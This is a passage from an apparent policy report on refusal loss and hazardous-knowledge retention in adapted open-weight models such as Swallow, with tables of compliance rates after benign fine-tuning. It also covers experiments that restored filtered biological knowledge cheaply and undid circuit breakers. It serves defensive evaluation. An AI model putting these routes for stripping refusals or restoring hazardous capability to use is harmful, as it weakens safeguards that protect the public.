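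OpenAI could extend its result by repeating the experiment with more pretraining data or in more subjects, but Alibaba would first have to publish a baseline. It makes little sense to leave this to adapting developers, because T-Bank and AI Singapore would each have to pay for the same test of the same Qwen3 base. Alibaba or a government institute could run the test once for everyone. Each adapting developer would then only have to measure what its own training changed.

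Gemma 4 falls between the two. Google may well have a result, but a developer adapting the model does not know which subjects the result covers, whether Google removed the model's refusals before testing, or how close the model came to a threshold. In practice, the developer is no better off than with Qwen3, though it has more reason to believe that someone would have stopped the release of a very dangerous model.

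### Limited capability and unpublished tests

DeepSeek's best defence is that V4 trails the leading models. CAISI put it about eight months behind, and McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, notes that DeepSeek acknowledges a gap in its technical paper. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* describes such an admission as unusual for a model release. A weaker model might seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe if more capable ones have been in use for months without causing one.

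But those more capable models were mostly closed, so their developers could filter answers and ban users. CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5, and OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. V4 may be less dangerous than GPT-5, since models with similar overall ability can differ in biology, but no published test has established whether it is.

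Because the frontier keeps moving, a developer that stays eight months behind it will eventually release a model as capable as any that worries people today. In cybersecurity, the lag is also shrinking. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten.

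Mistral can hardly use this defence for cybersecurity. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company claims to lead all open models in cyber defence and is courting businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. That worry gives Mistral a better argument. A hospital or ministry that cannot send its code to a foreign service needs a strong model it can run itself, and may gain more from Large 4 than attackers who already have other tools. This is a reasonable case for releasing the model, but it depends on how much the model would help attackers, which a dangerous-capability assessment would estimate.

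Developers can also reply that they tested their models but chose not to publish the results. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability but had not released the results. Other companies may have shared results only with European regulators. An unpublished test can still lead a developer to stop a dangerous release, which is the most important reason to test, and some details of biological tests should stay private.

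A developer could still publish a short summary that includes the final rating, whether testers removed the refusals, and the subject and amount of any extra training, without revealing any of the test questions. Even that would be much more useful than the V4 card to a developer adapting the model.

Testing also doesn't have to delay a release for long. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay probably made the published model safer, though further training could undo any refusals that Z.ai strengthened.

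## Japanese Swallow models and the evidence on lost refusals

A developer can measure what its own training changed in a model even if no hazard results were published for the base model. Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B is a Japanese version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers described their data and methods in unusual detail, but the scores they published cover neither refusals nor dangerous capabilities. In experiments on other models, training on harmless data often weakened refusals, sometimes badly, but the effect varied too much between models and languages to predict for a particular derivative. The evidence that hazardous knowledge survives such training is less direct.

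The model comes from the Swallow Project, which developed GPT-OSS Swallow. By February 2026 the project had released 135 models and recorded 2.3 million downloads, according to the Swallow team's *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development*.

### How the Swallow team made the 70B model

The Swallow team started from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had not tuned for conversation. The team's model card, *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), lists about 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining on Japanese and English web pages, Wikipedia in both languages, translated sentence pairs, mathematics and computer code.

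The Swallow team filtered its Japanese web text heavily. According to its web page for the models, the team removed duplicates from all the Japanese pages it could find in a public web archive, leaving 1.9 billion. It then trained a small program to recognise "educational" text, using about 60,000 Japanese Wikipedia articles on science, engineering and other academic subjects as examples. The other filters it describes concern writing quality, such as average sentence length. None of them targets hazardous content, and a preference for academic writing would tend to keep scientific material in.

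For the tuned version, released on 8 October 2024, the team machine-translated real user requests to chatbots into Japanese. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each, and a smaller Llama model picked the best. In a second version that December, Google's Gemma 2 27B wrote and graded the answers, and the team left out English examples. The team removed requests that contained personal information or followed a template, but does not mention any step for handling harmful ones.

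The team tested the models on ten Japanese datasets and nine English ones, covering general knowledge, translation, mathematics and coding, and on a separate Japanese conversation test. In the card, the team states that the models "have not been tuned to ensure outputs align with human intent" and safety considerations. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't give users a refusal rate to compare with that of Meta's model.

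*AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) reports an outside test of 12 models, including two earlier Swallow models built on Llama 3. In August 2024, people graded the models' answers to 183 sensitive questions in Japanese. The grades differed widely between models, even though the questions were straightforward and not meant to trick them. But the questions were designed around everyday risks, not around what an expert could do with a model's help, so even a good score would reveal little about biological or chemical misuse.

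### How much training the adaptation added

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives the compute that the Swallow team added:

6 × 70 billion × 200 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Swallow added about 1.3% to that. This is the ratio of 200 billion tokens to 15 trillion, because the parameter count is the same in both calculations. It is far below the one-third share in the European Union's guidance on modified models.

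The Llama run was still large for language adaptation. It used about 6.5 times the compute of continued pretraining for the larger GPT-OSS Swallow, even though that model saw more than twice as many tokens, because Llama uses all 70 billion parameters for every token while the GPT-OSS model uses only 5.1 billion.

An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could probably afford to repeat the 70B training run. When training the 8-billion-parameter Swallow, the team measured about 185 trillion operations per second on each processor. At that speed, the 70B run would take about 126,000 processor-hours, or roughly $380,000 at three dollars an hour.

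In experiments, a thousand harmless examples have been enough to change a model's refusals substantially, so a share of only 1.3% is poor evidence that the derivative will refuse much as its base does.

### Whether there were refusals to lose

Swallow 70B was built from a raw Llama model, which had no conversational tuning and so never had strong refusals. Meta trained its refusals into a different version of Llama, so Swallow 70B could not have lost them during continued pretraining. Any refusals it has come from the Swallow team's own tuning. If some of the translated requests were harmful and the Llama or Gemma teacher declined to answer them, Swallow would have learned to decline as well. But the selection step could have removed those examples, since a program that grades answers for usefulness may give refusals low scores.

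Other Swallow models started from tuned bases and did have refusals to lose.

| Model | Starting point | Where its refusals could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B Instruct (2024) | Raw Llama 3.1 70B | Answers written by Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B Instruct v0.2 (2024) | Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B | Whatever survived of Meta's tuning, and the teacher's answers |
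| GPT-OSS Swallow (2026) | OpenAI's tuned gpt-oss | Whatever survived of OpenAI's tuning, and answers written by gpt-oss |

The model card for the 8B model, the Swallow team's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), briefly notes the change of starting point. The team's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) explains that OpenAI never published a base version of gpt-oss, so the team had to continue pretraining from the finished model.

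That recipe differs from the 2024 one in ways that could help or harm refusals. The team mixed conversations and worked-out reasoning into the continued pretraining to preserve the model's existing abilities. The team then tuned the model on 1.1 million examples, including about 600,000 general conversations, with answers written by gpt-oss itself, according to the smaller model's card, the Swallow team's *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1* (2026). If gpt-oss refused any of those requests, the derivative would have been trained on its refusals. The last stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems, without the penalty commonly used to keep a model from drifting far from its starting point.

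The team filtered the new web text for quality with a program trained to imitate gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's content classifier. The team does not describe using this program to remove hazardous text.

The 2026 card carries the same safety warning as the 2024 cards. For Swallow 70B, the warning meant that nobody had given the model dedicated safety tuning. But OpenAI had given gpt-oss such tuning, so the important question for GPT-OSS Swallow is how much of it remains, and readers cannot tell from the warning. The Swallow Project released Qwen3 Swallow on the same day, using a similar three-stage recipe.

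Meta had already published the base Llama model, which anyone could use without having to get past refusals. This is a good argument in defense of Swallow 70B when the users are experts, who know how to get useful answers from a base model. The argument is weaker for novices, because the Swallow team turned a model that continues text into one that answers questions in fluent Japanese, which is more useful to them. The closest alternative for a novice was Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Whether Swallow refuses less often than that model is an open question that a few days of testing could settle.

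### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

In *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 Chat on several kinds of data, including Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), the models then produced more harmful content, as judged by GPT-4 against 11 criteria. Adding safety examples to the training reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

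Poppi and colleagues extended this work to multilingual models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Towards understanding the fragility of multilingual LLMs against fine-tuning attacks*, first released in 2024. They suggested that a model's safety may not depend on language. If so, a Japanese developer could test refusals in English and expect a similar result in Japanese.

More recent evidence makes that a risky assumption. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a Google model to help write 1,000 harmless requests and answers, then translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each of the nine versions, repeating every run three times. Including variations in the settings, they examined 357 models.

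They measured refusals in English and in the fine-tuning language with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers checked the translated requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that the three smallest models complied with, so a higher number means fewer refusals.

| Model | Language of fine-tuning | English requests: before | English requests: after | Requests in that language: before | Requests in that language: after |
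|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
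| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

After training on harmless Hindi examples, Gemma refused far less often and complied with more than three-quarters of the harmful English requests. The English-trained Llama hardly changed. Its compliance rate rose by four points, which could be chance, since a rate near 35% on 440 requests has a standard error of about two points. Qwen complied with fewer harmful requests after training, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, probably because it had become a worse model.

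The Hindi-trained Llama shows why a developer needs to test in both languages. It became more willing to answer harmful requests in English and less willing in Hindi, so a developer who tested only in Hindi would have concluded that the model had become safer.

The opposite happened with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. After Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages. Some of the rise in Portuguese may reflect better command of the language, because a model can't comply with a harmful request it misunderstands, but users receive more harmful answers either way.

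Hawkins and colleagues found smaller changes in the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models than in the smallest ones. If that trend continued, a 70-billion-parameter model would change even less. But *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which models tended to return to their pre-tuning behaviour when trained further, and larger models did so more. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting how Swallow's larger models behave.

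The study also used fairly aggressive training settings. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. When they reduced the influence of the additional weights, the Portuguese-trained Gemma complied with 36.8% of English requests instead of 72.0%. Gentler training can therefore limit the loss of refusals, although the same change made no difference to the Portuguese-trained Llama's answers in Portuguese.

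*RefusalGuard* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model the Swallow team used as the base for Swallow 8B Instruct v0.2. Fine-tuning it on OpenOrca, a general set of harmless instructions, lowered its refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests to between 60.5% and 65.5%, which the study describes as substantial degradation. Fine-tuning on harmless medical questions had a similar effect. The Swallow team trained the model for much longer but on different data, so Swallow's refusal rate may differ from these figures.

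### Why a small change can have a large effect

*SafeAnchor* cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which may partly explain the lost refusals. If a model begins with "I can't help with that", the rest of the refusal follows. Training that encourages the model to open every answer helpfully could therefore undo a refusal without changing much else.

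Hawkins and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the request as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over 44 harmful requests, did the same for 44 harmless ones, and subtracted:

v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, v, is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They calculated it before and after fine-tuning and measured how far it had moved:

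Δv = v(after) − v(before)

In both Llama models, compliance rose most where v moved only slightly, and refusals returned where it moved further. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, refusals became more common where v moved slightly. Training in English generally moved v the most but often changed the refusal rate the least.

These are correlations among small models, and the researchers compressed Δv to two dimensions before measuring its length, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But they are a good reason to test refusals rather than rely on the size of a change. Swallow's 1.3% of additional compute is an even cruder measure of change than Δv.

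More training did not necessarily do more damage either. The researchers repeated every run with three passes through the data instead of one and found the strongest effects after a single pass. Scores on a short test of academic knowledge rose along with compliance in the smallest Gemma model but fell as compliance rose in the smallest Llama model, so a developer cannot infer from good benchmark scores that a model's refusals are intact.

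### Continued pretraining on a tuned model

Fine-tuning on a thousand questions and answers differs from continued pretraining on billions of tokens of web text. In one respect, continued pretraining seems more likely to damage refusals, because plain text is not formatted as a conversation. A tuned model learns to respond to hidden markers that show where a user's request ends and its own answer begins. Developers usually leave these markers out when they train on plain text, so the model is trained to continue documents and gets no training in answering or declining requests.

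Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training directly in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They started with tuned 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an openly documented English model, and trained separate copies on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Each run on the smaller model used about one ten-thousandth of the compute used for Swallow 70B.

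Ordinary continued pretraining, which can change every weight, cut the models' average scores on English conversation and instruction-following tests by 34.1% and 32.3%. Average scores on the English-only tasks fell by 20.3% for the smaller model and 22.3% for the larger. Refusing is also a conversational skill, so losses this large are a reason to expect weaker refusals. The training method also affected the model's score on an English safety suite.

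The result should not be applied directly to Swallow. The experiment used languages at least 840 times rarer than English on the web, and its training text contained no English. The Swallow team mixed in English, mathematics and code to prevent forgetting, and for GPT-OSS Swallow it added conversations. These choices clearly protect ability, but whether they also protect refusals depends on whether the added conversations contain any.

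### Whether hazardous knowledge stays

The common claim about derivatives is that the knowledge stays while the refusals go. Testing it requires measuring both in the same model before and after adaptation. Let K be the score on a test of hazardous knowledge with refusals out of the way, and S, as before, the refusal rate. The claim predicts:

K(derivative) ≈ K(base) and S(derivative) < S(base)

For a derivative of a tuned model, K and S are both compared with that tuned model. But for Swallow 70B, K should be compared with the raw Llama, which supplied the knowledge, and S with Meta's tuned Llama, which has the refusals that users would otherwise meet.

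None of the adaptation experiments above reports both numbers. Hawkins and colleagues measured refusals and general knowledge, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a safety suite and general tasks, and *RefusalGuard* reports refusal rates and accuracy on the subject of the fine-tuning. The claim is plausible, but for language adaptation it depends on combining separate findings.

Swallow's own scores support the claim about knowledge. On MMLU, an English test of exam questions in many academic subjects, the 70B model scored 77.2, compared with 78.5 for its base. On the Japanese equivalent, the score rose from 66.9 to 70.9. The model evidently kept its base's academic knowledge through 200 billion tokens of further training. It probably kept most of the hazardous knowledge too, since that draws on the same sciences and the team had no method for removing it selectively. Casper and colleagues give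 a more general reason to expect this, citing evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during the original pretraining.

However, how much ability a derivative retains depends on how it is trained. The first 7-billion-parameter Swallow model, built from Llama 2, scored an average of 6.1 points lower in English than its base. Better data reduced the loss to 0.6 points for the 8B model built from Llama 3.1, and the 70B model gained about 1.5 points. Coding has been harder to preserve. The later Llama 3.3 Swallow 70B lost 14 points on a Japanese coding test, and the Swallow team reports that the loss exceeded 20 points before the team used a language model to clean up the code in its training data. Coding ability matters for cyberattacks, so this derivative may well be less dangerous than its base in that area.

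Measuring a model's knowledge in only one language can be misleading. The larger version of GPT-OSS Swallow scored lower than its base model on graduate-level science questions in English but higher on the Japanese version of the test. A hazard test in English alone might have made it look safer than its base, even though Japanese users would have found it more capable.

The best evidence that a model can lose its refusals but keep its knowledge comes from deliberate removal. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that this reduced refusals dramatically but left scores on hazardous-chemistry questions about the same. Training on billions of tokens changes far more than a model's refusals, so a derivative that loses them by accident could also lose some knowledge, as OLMo's results suggest might happen after careless training. It would then be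 less dangerous than the common claim implies, although no one should rely on a developer's mistakes for safety.

An experiment to settle this would take fairly little compute. The Swallow team has published the weights of both its raw and tuned models, and Meta's original weights are also available. A laboratory could run the same public hazard test and the same refusal test on all of them, in Japanese and English. It would only need to train the copies whose refusals it has to remove.

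### Keeping refusals during adaptation

Several groups have developed ways to prevent the damage. Yamaguchi and colleagues begin by finding the weights that matter most to the tuned model's existing abilities. They run 500 examples from its original tuning data through the model and give each weight a score:

importance = size of the weight × strength of the signals passing through it

The method adds up the scores for each column of weights, freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trains the rest on the new language. This reduced the average loss on English conversation and instruction-following from 34.1% to 5.9% in the smaller model, and from 32.3% to 4.7% in the larger. The method also beat every alternative tested on the English safety suite.

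The method did not make the models worse at the new languages. The smaller model outscored its counterpart trained with ordinary continued pretraining on every target-language test, and the larger model did so on most. The main practical difficulty is obtaining suitable examples. OLMo's tuning data is public, but Meta and many other developers of base models do not publish theirs, so a developer adapting one of their models would have to assemble a substitute. If that substitute contained no refusals, the method might not identify the weights that produce them.

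*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) selects training data instead of weights. Each training example changes the model's weights, and its gradient measures how strongly. In the paper's experiments, the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety and drove the model back towards its behaviour before tuning. Leaving them out and training on examples with moderate gradients preserved safety much better, while performance on the new tasks stayed competitive. The method needs no safety data, which makes it attractive for languages that have none. However, developers have to calculate the gradients and discard some of their data, which could be a serious loss in a language with little text.

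*RefusalGuard* protects the internal patterns linked to refusal while the rest of the model learns. In its experiments, this balanced safety and performance well for both medical questions and general instructions. Like the other two methods, it has to be applied during training, so it can't help a developer who has already finished training.

Merging can be done after adaptation and needs no further training. An earlier study, *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024), adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages, including Burmese and Tamil. It then blended each adapted model with its original and copied back the original weights for the markers that structure a conversation. The merged models consistently did better than the unadapted ones on safety tests in the new languages. Those tests covered truthfulness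 and toxic language, so they do not establish that the models still refused dangerous requests.

A year later, the same researchers were less optimistic about merging, writing in their work on OLMo that methods applied after training largely fail to prevent forgetting. In the Chichewa project described in the first section, however, merging restored most of the model's ToxiGen score. A developer can reasonably try merging because it takes few resources, but should not count on it.

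### Teaching refusals afresh

A model built from a raw base model, such as Swallow 70B, has no refusals to preserve and must learn them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) showed that adding safety examples to instruction tuning makes a model's answers less harmful with little effect on its general ability.

Suzuki and colleagues did the same in Japanese. Their AnswerCarefully dataset contains 1,800 sensitive questions written by people in Japan, with careful reference answers. They tuned LLM-jp-13B, a Japanese base model, on about 132,000 ordinary examples, with and without questions from the dataset, and tested it on 336 held-out questions.

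| Tuning data | Harmful answers | Acceptable answers | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| With 1,464 safety examples | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| With the same safety examples repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

The first row indicates what can happen when a developer tunes a raw model only to be helpful. Swallow's result could be better or worse, since its teacher models were safety-tuned and may have passed on some of their cautious behavior.

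The improvement took few safety examples, which made up about 1% of the tuning data, or 15% counting repetitions, and adding them did not make the model less useful. Most of the cost came from having people write the questions and answers. Translating an English dataset would have cost less, but it would have missed the details specific to Japanese culture that appeared in 27% of the Japanese questions.

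The model still gave harmful answers to about 15% of the questions, which were direct and of the same kind as those in its training. GPT-4 graded the answers, and its ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another, but only when it could see reference answers. A developer would also need to add questions about biological, chemical and cyber misuse before using the dataset to restore the refusals that matter most for catastrophic risk.

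Grading is difficult in other languages as well. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, testers found that models answering in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions. An automatic grader could easily mistake the warning for a refusal. When human and automatic grades disagreed, the testers gave priority to the human grade, which is a sensible rule for any developer that can find enough speakers of the language.

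*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* found that models given too many safety examples began to treat harmless requests as dangerous. A medical model that refused to discuss poisons, for example, would be of little use in a hospital, and its users would have good reason to replace it with one that refuses nothing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training for Llama and two other model families, checks each language for these unnecessary refusals with harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. It also keeps 16 languages out of the training to see whether the effect carries over to them. A national laboratory could use both checks.

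Preserving refusals once may also not be enough. *SafeAnchor* points out that existing methods deal with a single adaptation, while many models go through several. *Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B*, for example, was made by further training a Swallow model that was itself derived from Qwen3. If a base model refuses 98% of harmful requests and three successive developers each preserve 95% of the refusals they inherit, the final model would refuse about 84%. It would let through eight times as many harmful requests as the base, even though no developer had seen a large drop.

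## Experiments that add hazardous knowledge through new data

When a derivative stops refusing harmful requests, users can get hazardous knowledge that the base model already had. Adaptation could also make the derivative more capable of causing harm than its base, through new data, a new language or training in tool use. Experiments show that training a model on the right text increases its knowledge of hazardous biology. Ordinary medical and scientific text appears to add much less, though published hazard tests of real language-adapted models are hard to find.

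### Putting risky biology back into a model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text about risky biology would stay ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of English. The first 500 billion came from web pages. Half of the last 50 billion came from more web pages, and the other half came from scientific papers, Wikipedia, example instructions and similar sources.

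The researchers trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of terms typical of risky biology, which cut 8.4% of the web documents from the first stage. In the last stage, they used a gentler filter for some models: a small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, rechecked the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept.

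The researchers measured the result with the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Meta also used for Muse Spark. These questions cover background knowledge related to biological weapons, not instructions for making them. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

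EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the models. Its model card, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives these scores:

| Model | WMDP biology, options visible | WMDP biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, after 500 billion tokens | 38.3% | 36.1% | 42.8% |
| Unfiltered, after all 550 billion | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered, after 500 billion tokens | 33.3% | 25.7% | 43.5% |
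| Filtered, after all 550 billion, with the gentler filter in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering the training data brought the model close to random guessing on the version of the test with hidden options and barely affected its general knowledge. The unfiltered model had learned about risky biology from ordinary web pages and papers, though nobody had deliberately collected such material. A developer who adapts a filtered base model with unfiltered text could therefore restore some of the knowledge that the base developer removed.

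To test this kind of reversal directly, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on about 24,000 papers related to biological threats, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, reports that every model's score rose, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one.

That is very little text by the standards of language adaptation. The Swallow team trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 200 billion tokens:

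305 million ÷ 200 billion ≈ 0.15%

If papers of this kind had made up just 0.15% of Swallow's training text, the model would have trained on as much text from them as the models in the experiment did. The effect might have been weaker, because the experiment used the papers alone, whereas continued pretraining would mix them with billions of tokens on other subjects.

### What ordinary text did

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the extra training with Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers, and the filtered models' scores on risky biology did not improve. They ran the same test on models that had been trained on the risky text and later put through circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. Those models quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge. Training on harmless text thus undid this safeguard, much as it can weaken refusals,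 but it did not supply facts that a model had never learned.

The table also suggests that ordinary science adds little hazardous knowledge. The filtered model's last stage included scientific papers that had passed the classifier. Its two WMDP scores rose by about one point each, which could easily be chance, while its general-knowledge score rose by 1.4 points. The unfiltered model gained 4.7 points with the options visible but only 0.3 with them hidden. Some of the 4.7-point gain may therefore come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions, since the last stage included many example instructions.

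No model on EleutherAI's list combines filtered pretraining with an unfiltered last stage. Such a model would be the closest match to a national model built on a filtered base. Training one from the published weights would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and cost less than $9,000 under the higher-efficiency assumption used earlier for GPT-OSS Swallow.

The result would matter because many developers of open models filter their training data, including OpenAI for gpt-oss. EleutherAI points out that these developers do not report how they filter, how much they remove or what effect it has. A developer adapting such a model therefore cannot tell which gaps in the model's knowledge its own data might fill. Filters may also work worse outside English. Casper and colleagues list the internet's many languages among the reasons filtering is difficult, and an English word list would not match the same terms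 in Thai script. A developer that wants to preserve the base model's gaps would have to build its own filter for the new language.

### How far the experiment reaches

O'Brien and colleagues studied models of a single size, without instruction tuning, on one subject. They warn that other attack methods could recover more. Their models were weak by current standards, and answering background questions takes much less ability than guiding someone through an attack.

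They also acknowledge that 305 million tokens is little for a determined attacker. Computing power is hardly an obstacle, since one such training run would cost about $50. Good data is more expensive. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. This is reassuring about attackers with few resources, but less so about an industrial or government laboratory that already holds specialist data and wants a model trained on it.

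The researchers also trained models on biology papers that another AI model had rewritten to be false, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess which answers looked right. A medical derivative could gain points on WMDP for the same reason. A developer could easily mistake that rise for added hazardous knowledge, and so should check it with questions that don't show the answer options and with practical tasks.

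The small gains from OpenAI's malicious biology training can be reconciled with *Deep Ignorance* because gpt-oss already had a good deal of biology knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues gave models text on a subject that their earlier training had barely covered. New data probably adds the most capability where the base model lacks knowledge, which is also where a developer can learn least about the derivative by testing the base model.

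### Restoring virus data to biological models

Researchers have run similar experiments on protein models, which predict the sequence of building blocks in a protein much as a language model predicts words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained these models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out viral proteins made most of the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected predictions for other proteins.

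The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data. Even the largest matched its unfiltered counterpart after less than $80 of training. The cost rose with model size, so the effects of filtering might last longer in much larger models.

The researchers also fine-tuned a filtered model on data that the filter had allowed, laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the model's original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

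Wikipedia text had no such effect on the language models, perhaps because it was so far removed from the missing subject. The protein model was trained on the same task with closely related material. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to that material might be ordinary microbiology text, so the Wikipedia result is only weak evidence that a large microbiology corpus would be harmless.

Restoring excluded data does not always restore much ability. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful human viruses, it was slightly better than chance at predicting which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus escape antibodies. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,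 while a specialised tool scored 0.8. The tuned model also predicted the sequences of unfamiliar viruses slightly better than a version tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in the hidden layers of a model trained on filtered data, where common techniques can recover it.

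These results apply only partly to language models. Public databases label sequences by species, so researchers can remove viruses as a category and later put them back. Hazardous knowledge in text is scattered, unlabeled, across papers, textbooks and forums. The protein models are also far smaller than most national language models. Most importantly, the experiments measured how well a model predicts sequences, but a language model is dangerous mainly because it can explain, plan and correct mistakes for an untrained person. Maiwald and colleagues make no claim about how much harm any of their models could cause.

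A gap in a model's training data protects the public only while people who have the missing data choose not to use it. That lesson does carry over to language models, and a developer adapting one might fill such a gap without knowing it was there.

### A medical model at the end of a chain

Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, took the Swallow team's version of Llama 3 70B and continued pretraining it on medical text. The model card for Preferred Networks' *Llama3-Preferred-MedSwallow-70B* gives average scores on five years of Japan's medical licensing examination:

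| Model | Made by | Average score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 334.6 | – |
| Llama 3 Swallow 70B | Swallow team | 348.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 Preferred MedSwallow 70B | Preferred Networks | 395.2 | 46.6 |

The medical training raised the score more than three times as much as the language training had. The final model scored slightly above GPT-4, which averaged 388.8. Testing only Swallow would have missed most of the change. The card warns against using the model for clinical diagnosis but reports no tests of refusals or dangerous capabilities.

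The higher examination scores show that training on a specialist corpus can change a 70-billion-parameter model considerably, so the developer should measure related hazards instead of assuming that they stayed the same. The scores are not evidence that the model is dangerous, because the examination tests skill at treating patients, which overlaps only slightly with making a weapon. The weights of all three models are public, and running WMDP on each would be a first check that needs little compute.

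The check should include English. *Development and bilingual evaluation of Japanese medical large language model* (2024) found that tuning a mainly English base model on Japanese medical data improved its medical scores in both languages. Knowledge added in Japanese may therefore also help English-speaking users, and people looking for risky models might not think to examine a Japanese one.

Chains also make it easy to choose the wrong comparison. Preferred Networks would naturally compare its model with Swallow, and the Swallow team would compare Swallow with Llama. Each could find its own change acceptable while nobody measured the total change from Llama to the Preferred Networks model. A derivative's capability should be compared with that of the most recent earlier model in the chain that someone assessed for danger.

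Casper and colleagues note that it is also harder to work out who is accountable for harm when a model passes through many parties, often in several countries. Preferred Networks knows what medical text it added but not all the data Meta used, and Meta may never learn that the medical model exists.

### Ordinary domain text and rare material

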